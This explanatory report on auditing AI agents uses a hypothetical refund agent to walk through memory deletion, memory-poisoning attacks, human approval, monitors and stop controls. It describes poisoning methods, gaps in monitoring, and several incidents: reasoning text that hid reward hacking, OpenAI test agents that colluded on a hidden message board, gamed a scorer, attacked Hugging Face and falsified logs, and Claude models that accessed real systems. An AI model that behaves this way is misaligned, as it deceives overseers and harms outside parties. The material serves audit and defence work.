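4. In new sessions, the auditor asks for the information directly, asks what the agent knows about the customer, and tries requests that pose as technical commands. Chen and colleagues used these three kinds of question.
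5. The auditor searches the databases, summaries, caches and logs for the strings and their paraphrases, and checks whether the vector index still returns the old entries.
6. After the maker's stated period for keeping backups, the auditor restores the oldest remaining backup to an isolated computer and searches that too.

For step 5, the auditor has to examine the database and index files directly rather than rely on an ordinary database search. *Forget the Lineage* notes that deleted text can survive in unused parts of a database file, and deleted embeddings can remain in an index that has only marked them as deleted.

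If the auditor recovers nothing in 300 independent trials, the upper bound is again 1.0%, this time on the recovery rate. This result is very strong evidence against the failure that Chen and colleagues found, since a 20% recovery rate would almost certainly show up within 30 trials. It is weaker evidence against a fault that affects one customer in 500, such as a deletion that fails when a summary is being written at the same moment.

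The check before deletion can change this result considerably. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, only about 21% of the marked strings were recoverable from short summaries, even without any deletion. At that rate, only 63 of the 300 strings would have been in the summaries before deletion. Finding none of them afterwards gives an upper bound of 4.6% for those cases. Without step 2, the auditor would have credited the deletion control with losses that the summariser caused.

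The audit report should give a separate result for each memory store, because 300 clean answers provide no evidence about a backup the auditor never opened.

An agent may still be able to infer a personal fact after it has been deleted. A customer might tell the agent that she has coeliac disease and later delete that message. Notes about her refunds for ordinary bread and her questions about gluten-free flour would remain, and a model could easily work out the diagnosis from them. *MemCut* (2026) tests for this problem with 456 invented secrets in long conversations, each with a list of the other records that help to reveal it. Across five memory designs and four models, a major obstacle was finding all the relevant records. An auditor can use cases like these to check whether the agent still reveals a deleted fact, but the maker and the shop have to decide how much related information a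 deletion should remove. Removing every bread refund might protect the customer's privacy but destroy records that the shop needs.

### How well memory poisoning works

In experiments by Shao and colleagues, an agent's own experience with refunds misled it. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants the misleading entry. The attacker need not be present when the entry takes effect, which makes the cause harder to find.

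Pulipaka and colleagues studied attackers who could alter a document that a user gives to an assistant but could not access the assistant's memory. They used 700 pairs of documents and false memories. Of these, 500 were meant to change how the assistant talks or what it believes about the user, and 200 were meant to change its actions. They tested six models and measured the writing, retrieval and use of the false memories separately.

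When the models controlled their own memory tools, the attack got GPT-5.5 to store 99.8% of the false memories about conversation and 91.5% of those about actions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 64.2% and 6.5%. In later sessions on a related subject, a memory manager retrieved the false entries at least 90% of the time. Once an entry about actions was in the prompt, the models acted on it in 60% to 89% of related tasks. The rates of retrieving and acting on false entries were both much lower on unrelated subjects.

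With all the stages combined, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks involving actions, depending on the model. An auditor who reported only this combined rate would miss that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored the false memories about actions but acted on 60% of those it retrieved. Its resistance therefore depended mostly on not storing them, which wouldn't help if a false entry arrived another way, such as when a shop imported old customer notes.

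Defences worked unevenly. An automatically optimised warning in the system prompt cut the share of false conversation memories that GPT-5.4 stored from 99.4% to zero, and the share rose only to 2.6% when the attackers adapted to the warning. The same warning cut Kimi K2.6's share from 95% to 6.2%, but adapted attacks raised it to 64.6%. An auditor who ran only the original attack would have reported that the defence worked well on both models. GPT-5.5 also became more resistant when the researchers changed the software around it to a setup in the style of Claude's or Gemini's.

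The attack also succeeded in 24 of 25 manual trials on both ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers picked attacks that had already worked in the lab, so these trials show that commercial products were vulnerable but don't estimate how often an arbitrary attack would work. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

In *MemPoison* (2026), ten agents answered 91% to 97% of tasks correctly with clean memories, but with poisoned memories and no defences, 55% to 67% of responses shifted towards the attacker's target. A high score on ordinary customer requests is therefore poor evidence that an agent can resist false memories. Poison that arrived through tool results or other agents did more damage than poison in user messages, so testing the refund agent only through its chat window would probably understate the risk. Some attacks needed several entries that each looked plausible alone, so a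 filter that checks one entry at a time could easily miss them.

Auditors should be careful about applying attack success rates from studies like these to the agent they are auditing. In 2025 Dong and colleagues reported that attackers who could only send ordinary queries planted false memories more than 95% of the time and achieved their aim more than 70% of the time on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) argues that these tests largely used idealised conditions. For the refund agent, the relevant number is the share of attack attempts that end in a refund against the shop's policy when the memory already holds a realistic number of genuine notes.

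### Restoring an earlier state

Deleting a poisoned note may not be enough, because the agent may have copied it into summaries or drawn a general rule from it. The 2026 survey of memory security warns that contamination can return from such copies after an apparent cleanup.

An auditor can rehearse the recovery on a copy of the system. The auditor saves the memory, adds a marked false rule, runs a simulated week of customer service and then asks the maker's staff to undo the damage. The auditor then searches for the rule and any entries derived from it, and repeats the requests the agent was given before the rule was added. Restoring the memory to its state before that week would remove the rule but also every genuine note made since, so the auditor should report how many good entries were lost. A real recovery would be harder because the staff wouldn't know which day to go back to, and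 restoring the memory can't reverse refunds the agent has already paid.

Restoration can also undo deletions. If a customer erased her data on Wednesday and the maker restores Monday's backup on Friday, her data comes back. Some memory designs keep old data even without a restoration. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called Kumiho that keeps every old version of a memory for auditing and excludes outdated ones from normal retrieval. The history would help an auditor trace a poisoned note, but it would also retain the data of a customer who asked for deletion. The maker of the refund agent could keep a list of deletion requests and reapply it after every restoration. To check this, the auditor should restore a backup from before the deletion test and see whether the marked records reappear.

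### Criteria an auditor can use today

OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), a list of security risks compiled with more than 100 experts, includes "Memory & Context Poisoning" as ASI06. Velida quotes several of the entry's nine guidelines, including scanning new memories before saving them, isolating users' sessions, keeping sensitive data for as short a time as possible and recording sources. Another is to stop an agent from automatically feeding its own output back into trusted memory. Many memory systems feed output back in a similar way whenever they write new memories from old ones, so an auditor would have to ask which derived memories the agent trusts, and why.

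The guidelines are advice, so an auditor still has to turn them into pass-or-fail criteria. OWASP also publishes the AI Security Verification Standard, which is closer to what an auditor needs because its requirements are testable. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements, with a chapter on memory, embeddings and vector databases. It assigns each requirement to one of three levels and recommends at least the middle level for most systems in live use. The maker and the auditor could agree on that level for the refund agent before testing begins.

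AIUC-1 partly covers agent memory through its mandatory requirement to keep one customer's data from reaching another. *Prevent cross-customer data exposure*, an unofficial copy of the requirement on myctrl.tools, lists a data processing agreement or terms of service as typical evidence for one of its controls. Such a document can show that customers agreed to let the company combine their data, but a buyer concerned about leaks would also need the results of a test that checks whether customers' data stays separate.

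Common formats would make these tests easier, because an auditor now has to learn each product's memory system from scratch. In June 2026, a group at the web standards body W3C adopted a charter to develop a common way for agents to store, share and erase memory, according to W3C's *Version 1.0 Charter Adopted* (2026). The group does not have a standard yet, but its plans include tamper-evident records and cryptographic erasure, in which a company encrypts data and later destroys the key so that even copies in old backups become unreadable.

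### The agent keeps changing after the audit

An agent with persistent memory changes through ordinary use, even if nobody updates it. If the refund agent handles 2,000 conversations a week and saves one note from each, it will have about 100,000 new notes a year after the audit. The model, prompt and settings could still match the fingerprints in the auditor's report.

In the notation of Pulipaka and colleagues, the auditor can test *W*, *R* and *G*, but *M* keeps growing. The auditor can therefore report how the agent writes, retrieves and deletes notes, and how it behaved with the test memories, but can only predict whether it will follow the refund policy with next year's notes. That prediction is more credible if the test memories varied widely in size and content, including some larger than any shop has yet accumulated.

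The maker can also limit how much the memory changes after the auditor tests it. If notes expire after 90 days, an old mistake has less time to spread, unless the agent copies it into a new note first. The maker could run a fixed set of refund requests against a copy of the live memory every week and alert the auditor when the answers change. This would probably catch a sudden collapse like the one Shao and colleagues simulated, but only after the harmful experience had entered the memory.

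Audit findings stay valid longest when they concern controls that the agent's memory can't alter. If the payment software itself rejects any refund above $500 without approval, that limit holds whatever the agent's notes contain. The person who approves larger refunds is less protected, because a poisoned note can also distort the summary the agent gives them.

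## Auditing human oversight of an agent

When the refund agent requests approval for a $640 refund, the employee on duty might see the amount, a summary that the agent wrote, and two buttons. If the employee always clicks "approve", the maker can still truthfully say that a person approves every refund above $500. An auditor needs to ask whether each oversight feature exists, whether it operates when it should, and whether the people using it catch errors. For the refund agent, the checks could look like this:

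| Feature | Does it exist? | Does it operate when it should? | Do people catch errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | Read the settings for the $500 limit | Look for payments and standing permissions that skip the step | Plant improper requests and count the rejections |
| Logs | Open one and read it | Compare it with the payment provider's records | Ask staff to explain a disputed refund from the log alone |
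| Automated monitoring | List the monitors and what each one reads | Calculate the share of the agent's activity that reaches them | Plant bad actions and see what staff do about the alerts |
| Escalation to a person | Read the rule for handing over | Trigger it, including at night | Time the response and judge the decision |
| Stopping | Find the button | Press it while the agent is working | Stage a malfunction and time how long staff take to notice |

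### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, provides a useful set of criteria. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some of those used in hiring, so it probably doesn't cover the refund agent. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider either builds the measures in or specifies them for the organisation that will use the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

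- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

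For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

Article 14 doesn't specify how often overseers have to catch an error. A company could warn its staff about automation bias in a training slide, and they could remember the warning but still approve everything. To test the refund agent against Article 14, an auditor would have to add numerical thresholds, such as "approvers reject at least 90% of planted improper refunds" or "the agent stops within ten seconds".

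### Who approves what

Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 agents and found three developer tools that asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files, and four browser agents that asked only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Users of five of the 30 agents, including the browser agents Browser Use and Perplexity Comet, could not easily intervene once a task had started. HubSpot's Breeze required approval by default, but agents that started automatically could run in the background without approval.

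Users also switch approval off. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. An auditor of the refund agent should ask for the equivalent figures, such as how many shops have raised the limit or let software approve requests.

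When the prompts did appear, users approved 97% of them. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Anthropic suspects that many people click through by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't establish this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97 in 100 requests were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which is more telling because it suggests that they read plans more closely than individual commands. But people also reject safe plans that aren't what they wanted. Measuring how many errors reviewers miss requires knowing how many errors there were.

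### An experiment with planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier that Anthropic had built to replace manual approval blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

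Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. The testers also worked in an artificial environment and had no projects of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. The 13.6% of errors they caught is not a good estimate of what a shop manager would catch when approving refunds from the shop's own account. But the figure is low enough to worry about, since a manager who did four times as well would still miss nearly half of the errors.

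The results also show that a second layer of protection can add little. The classifier let 116 commands through, and the testers caught six of them. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. A company that advertises "automated screening plus human review" should be able to say how many errors the two catch together.

Data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those using manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

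On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making the classifier the default for new sessions on several plans, so a July audit of the approval prompts would be out of date for most new customers on those plans.

### A seeded-error test on the refund agent

An auditor can run a similar experiment, called a seeded-error test, on the people who approve large refunds.

1. The auditor writes 50 refund requests above $500 that each break one of the shop's written rules. Some ask for more than the customer paid, some concern an item that the shop has already refunded, and some come with a summary that contradicts the delivery record. Two people who know the rules independently confirm that each request should fail.
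2. The requests enter the normal queue over several weeks, mixed with about 5,000 real ones. If improper requests turned up every few minutes, the approvers would probably look harder than usual.
3. The staff know that the shop runs such tests from time to time, but not when. A block in the payment software prevents the planted refunds from paying out even if someone approves them.
4. The auditor records each decision, the time it took and which records the approver opened. The auditor also counts how many genuine requests the staff wrongly rejected, because someone who rejected everything would catch all 50 planted ones.

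Suppose the staff reject 38 of the 50. The observed catch rate *p* is 76%, but another 50 requests would probably give a slightly different figure. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where *n* is the number of planted requests and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 38 out of 50, this gives 63% to 86%. The last column of the table applies each result to a shop that receives 80 improper requests a month.

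| Rejected, of 50 | Catch rate | 95% interval | Improper refunds paid, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14% | 7% to 26% | 59 to 74 |
| 38 | 76% | 63% to 86% | 11 to 30 |
| 48 | 96% | 87% to 99% | 1 to 11 |

A test with 50 requests that should be rejected can identify a poor approval step, but it is too small to distinguish a decent one from an excellent one. If the pass mark is a 90% rejection rate, 38 rejections is a clear fail, while 48 is inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval lies entirely above 90% only if the approver rejects all 50.

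The average can also hide large differences between people. Five approvers might see ten planted requests each. If four of them together reject 38 of their 40 and the fifth approves all ten, the overall rejection rate is still 76%, but fraudulent requests are likely to be approved whenever the fifth person is on duty. The interval would then be a misleading forecast, since next month's rate would depend mainly on the staff rota.

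The remedy for the 12 missed requests depends on why people missed them. If the agent's summary claimed that the courier had lost the parcel, and the approver had to open another program to see the signature on delivery, the maker should put the delivery record on the approval screen. If the record was already on the screen and the approver clicked after two seconds, the shop might need fewer requests per person or a higher limit for small risks. The decline during long sessions in Anthropic's experiment suggests that the number of requests matters.

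### What logs prove

An approval log might record that Maria's account approved request 8812 for $640 at 14:03:22. If the log is genuine, it proves that someone or something using her account approved the request before the payment. It does not prove that Maria read the request, or even that she was at the keyboard, since colleagues share passwords and a script can click a button. A log that also records when the request appeared on her screen is more useful, because an approval two seconds later is good evidence that she didn't open the delivery record. A delay of five minutes doesn't show that she did open it, since she may have been doing something else.

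Most logs leave out what the approver saw. If the agent's summary contained a mistake that someone has since corrected, an auditor who opens the request today will see only the corrected summary and wonder why the approver accepted it. The software should save the screen's contents with each decision. If a standing rule allowed the action without a human decision, the log should identify the rule and who created it.

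A company can make its log tamper-evident by giving each entry a digital fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(entryᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *H* is the function that computes the fingerprint. Anyone who alters entry 500 changes its fingerprint and all the later ones. The maker could recalculate the whole chain after an alteration, so the auditor should save a copy of the latest fingerprint, perhaps every day. This method protects logged entries but can't reveal an event that the software never logged.

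The records that users receive vary a lot. Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 agents provided detailed traces of their actions and visible reasoning. Six showed only summarised reasoning, without detailed records of tool use. A shop given only a summary might read that the agent "checked the order and issued a refund" but be unable to see which order it checked.

### Why written reasoning is uncertain evidence

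Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Training can change this text without improving the model's behaviour, so the text may be unreliable evidence even when it seems to explain why the agent paid a refund.

Google found an example in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task properly, had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

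Someone who searched the model's reasoning for admissions of shortcuts would have reported a great improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, admissions stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that penalising what the model wrote in its reasoning caused the drop. This was one small run, and the signs of shortcuts in the solutions are only indirect evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

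Even at the end of the run, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so reading its reasoning is still a good way to find problems. But a lack of admissions is weak evidence that there was no problem. Auditors who rely on reasoning text should ask whether any training rewarded or penalised it, even by accident. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be very good at this, but that the test that revealed it did not exist when the model was released.

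The classifier that approves Claude Code's actions sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic deliberately withholds the agent's explanations and the results its tools return. According to Anthropic, this prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision. It also means the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up. A human auditor of the refund agent can avoid this trade-off by comparing the payment with the order before reading the agent's explanation.

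### Automated monitoring

An automated monitor can check far more actions than people can. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 agents either offered users no usage monitoring or only notified them when they reached a usage limit. For many business agents, public documents did not show whether anyone could monitor individual runs.

Where a company publishes a monitor's catch rate, the figure depends heavily on what the company tested it with. Before release, Anthropic tested its classifier on three sets of cases:

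- It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.
- It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what an employee wanted.
- It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents.

The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday mistakes, but it rests on about nine misses, so the Wilson interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. These rates apply only to actions that reach the classifier, and Anthropic lets Claude Code read files and edit those inside the user's project without this check.

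In later tests, Apollo Research gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks to learn from and held back another. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, which caught about half of the held-back attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

It can be hard to tell how much a monitor contributes to an agent's safety. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 scenarios ten times each in which attackers tried to hijack the agent through outside text. With the monitor, a classifier, turned on, no attack succeeded against three Claude models. With the additional safeguards off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09%. The models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, so the test provides little evidence about how much the classifier helps.

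Some catch rates compare one monitor with another. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 assess each of its own conversations for misuse by the user. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. But harmful conversations that both monitors miss don't lower the 78%, so an auditor would still need to plant known cases of misuse or have people read a random sample of conversations.

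Even a 1% false-positive rate can overwhelm the people who review a monitor's alerts. Suppose the refund agent handles 100,000 conversations a month, of which 100 are fraudulent, and the monitor catches 78% of the frauds but also flags 1% of the legitimate conversations. It will flag 78 frauds and 999 legitimate conversations, so about 13 in every 14 alerts will be false. The employee who reviews them may soon start to dismiss alerts as automatically as other people approve requests. An auditor should therefore plant some of the test cases among the alerts, to test the employee as well as the monitor.

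### Anthropic's description of its internal monitoring

AI developers also use agents in their own work. An appendix to the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors this use. It distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which reviews an agent's actions afterwards, from measures that can block an action. The part on asynchronous monitoring covers automated "offline" monitoring, how Anthropic evaluated it, and its use during training. The blocking measures include isolated environments for agents, reviews of proposed code changes, classifiers and security for the model's weights. The appendix also discusses important limitations.

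The timing of review matters because someone who discovers a problem the next morning can still repair a bad code change but can't bring back a stolen model. The report therefore assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

The list of measures does not show how much agent use the monitoring covered. According to rud.is, the monitoring missed some use of agents and sampled only 0.2% of the activity on one of the routes it covered. At that rate, a bad session has a one in 500 chance of review, and there would need to be about 1,500 bad sessions for a 95% chance that at least one is reviewed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, reported that the company had since extended offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

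Auditors also need to check how a company describes its tests. In April 2026, Anthropic amended an earlier risk assessment to clarify that a test of its monitoring had covered one key component, not the full system. Outside testers have found weaknesses in AI companies' internal monitoring, so an auditor has good reason to look beyond the description. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the report. Such a review can find gaps in the argument, but it can't establish whether the monitors were running.

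To confirm the appendix, an auditor would need:

- a list of every route by which employees and automated jobs run agents, built from computing and billing records instead of the monitoring logs;
- the share of activity that the monitors read on each route, with the dates of any changes;
- the versions and settings of the monitors, and the full results of Anthropic's own tests, including the misses;
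- permission to plant harmless but suspicious actions in live use without warning the staff who respond to alerts;
- a sample of past alerts, with who read each one, how soon, and what they did;
- a record of each time a blocking measure was off or an employee overrode it;
- interviews with employees who use the agents.

Anthropic has proposed making some of this public. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how well people can oversee agents' actions and intervene in them. The company also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. These evaluators could verify the list of routes, which readers of the report can't do.

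### Escalation to a person

Escalation rules determine when an agent has to hand a decision to a person. In Claude Code, a classifier blocks a dangerous action and tells the agent to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. If the agent runs without a user interface, the software ends the process, according to Anthropic.

An auditor can test a rule like this by trying to trigger it. For the refund agent, the auditor might make exactly as many forbidden requests as should cause a handover, then try again with one fewer, or with innocent questions in between. A rule that counts only consecutive blocked requests would miss a fraudster who alternates between forbidden and innocent ones. Counting all blocked requests in a session would catch this, unless the fraudster can reset the count by opening a new chat.

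The auditor should also check what happens when nobody answers a request for approval. If a request arrives at 2 a.m. and the software pays the refund automatically after an hour, the maker's claim of human approval is false at night. Automatically rejecting the request would be safer but would annoy honest customers, so the shop may be tempted to change the setting. The auditor should include weekends and the busiest day of the year in the test, and judge the quality of the decisions as well as their speed. An employee who sees only "refund blocked, please review" may approve the refund just to clear the queue.

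### Stopping the agent

Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others had no documented stop option even though they could run autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's agents. On some business platforms, customers could only stop all their agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. The researchers relied on documentation and did not test the controls.

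A proper test interrupts the agent at points where stopping could cause problems. For example, the auditor might press stop just after a shop's refund agent has issued store credit but before it has cancelled the matching cash refund. The auditor then checks whether the customer received both, whether a second agent continued the task, and whether scheduled jobs restarted an hour later. These checks reflect what a "safe state" in Article 14 of the EU AI Act means in practice. The shop also needs a procedure for reversing payments where the payment provider allows it.

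The time people take to notice a problem may matter much more than the speed of the stop button. Suppose a faulty agent pays 40 wrongful refunds an hour, averaging $60 each, and each is too small to need approval. If the staff notice after three hours, the shop has lost $7,200. A stop button that takes ten seconds to work adds less than $7 to that loss. An auditor could stage such a fault with test accounts and measure how long somebody takes to stop the agent. The auditor should also ask the staff whether they feel free to stop it. If the only control shuts down every agent in the shop on its busiest day, a junior employee who sees a few odd refunds may well decide to wait for the manager.

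## What outside assessors found inside AI companies

In 2026, several AI developers let outsiders study the agents they use and test internally. Most of these assessors came from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Some worked from a single document, while others had eleven weeks of interviews and internal data. The companies had a say in what the assessors could examine and publish, which affects how much readers can conclude from the results.

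Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR does not accept payment for its evaluations. The companies do give it free access and tokens, the units they use to bill customers for using a model.

### Agents inside four companies

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a "rogue deployment" between February 16 and March 16, 2026. METR uses this term for a group of agents that runs on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission.

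Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes before it acts. The companies also supplied non-public information on what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. The public report covers all four companies together.

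METR organised its evidence by means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions that agents can take, motive is whether they might try, and opportunity is whether an attempt could get past the safeguards. For example, an agent with the skill to copy itself to another computer has the means, but no opportunity if the network blocks the transfer.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The finding concerns what agents could have done, not whether any had done it. No single company could have reached this conclusion, since each knows only its own models. Readers can't use it to choose between the four companies, because METR tried not to invite comparisons.

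The contracts did not let the companies approve the public report, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. However, any company could leave silently until it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn. A company with bad results has the most reason to leave, so the companies that remain can look better than the original group.

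The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

METR acknowledges that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions because it depends on good relations with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant. Any careful auditor would drop a claim they couldn't defend, but a wish to stay on good terms pushes close calls in the companies' favour, and readers can't see how many there were. METR stands by its conclusions and wants future assessments to have clearer rules on disclosure.

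METR has published two exercises in which assessors attacked a company's safeguards directly. In the first, published in March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security. In the second, published in October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another independent research group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities, which disproves any claim that the monitoring catches everything. Because skilled people were looking for weak points, the results don't show how often the monitoring would miss an ordinary agent's mistakes.

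### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and one from Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. They published their findings on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report is 91 pages long, and OpenAI published its own 37-page account the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

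The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August to answer their questions about how it had put the data together. After they pointed out that the data were still incomplete, it invited them for two more days in the middle of the month and gave them a fuller set. The extra visits allowed them to correct at least one mistake. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word in the agents' messages, referred to a stage of a project, but on the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had organised much of the work.

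OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden text. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

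Many of these agents had impossible tasks because of unintended faults in the benchmark, so they worked together on ways to trick the automatic scorer, and this led to the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

Testing each agent alone would have revealed little of this. Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked their own tasks to gather information for the others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinator. By the Wilson formula, the share among all the agents is probably between 17% and 48%.

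In roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, the agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions, always on a small scale. Any auditor who relies on logs would therefore have to compare the transcript with a record that the agent can't write to, because even a tamper-evident log would not reveal the falsification.

The investigation covers the warnings that OpenAI missed in much less detail. OpenAI set the scope as June 26 to July 13, which included precursor activity as well as the attack. (Fortune gives the start as July 7, when many of the key events began.) But the investigators reviewed almost no transcripts from before July 7, and they discuss the precursors only briefly. OpenAI also excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of its own infrastructure, its internal investigation and its planned repairs. Readers therefore have to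 rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of why the early signs did not lead it to prevent the attack.

The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The data was also missing a small fraction of the communication and activity related to the attack.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let them publish only 30, so they paraphrased others. They wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. After OpenAI commented, they also made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage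 other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack primarily to a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI says it brought in external advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, and that the assessment by METR and Redwood Research informed its own analysis. This does not mean that METR confirmed OpenAI's account, because METR did not see the report before publication and checking its claims was outside the scope of the investigation.

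### What Anthropic's own search missed

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It encouraged other AI companies to do the same.

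The scan was incomplete. In a later assessment, Anthropic explains that it used AI agents for the search because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and that the search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. The company found them in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target.

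Before METR had discovered anything, Anthropic's staff found the missing transcripts because they had to assemble material for an outsider. Nobody had noticed the gap when the material was only for the company's own use. A bigger search of the original set would not have found the fourth incident, because it wasn't in that set. An auditor of the refund agent would create the same pressure by asking for a complete list of payments before drawing a sample.

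Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed these in a second scan. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

This is reassuring about coverage, but it gives little information about how often the scan misses an incident. By the formula for clean samples, finding four incidents out of four is consistent with a miss rate of up to 53%. The rate could be even higher, since Anthropic already knew about all four when it started the larger search. A stronger check would be a seeded-error test, in which an outsider hides realistic fake incidents among the transcripts.

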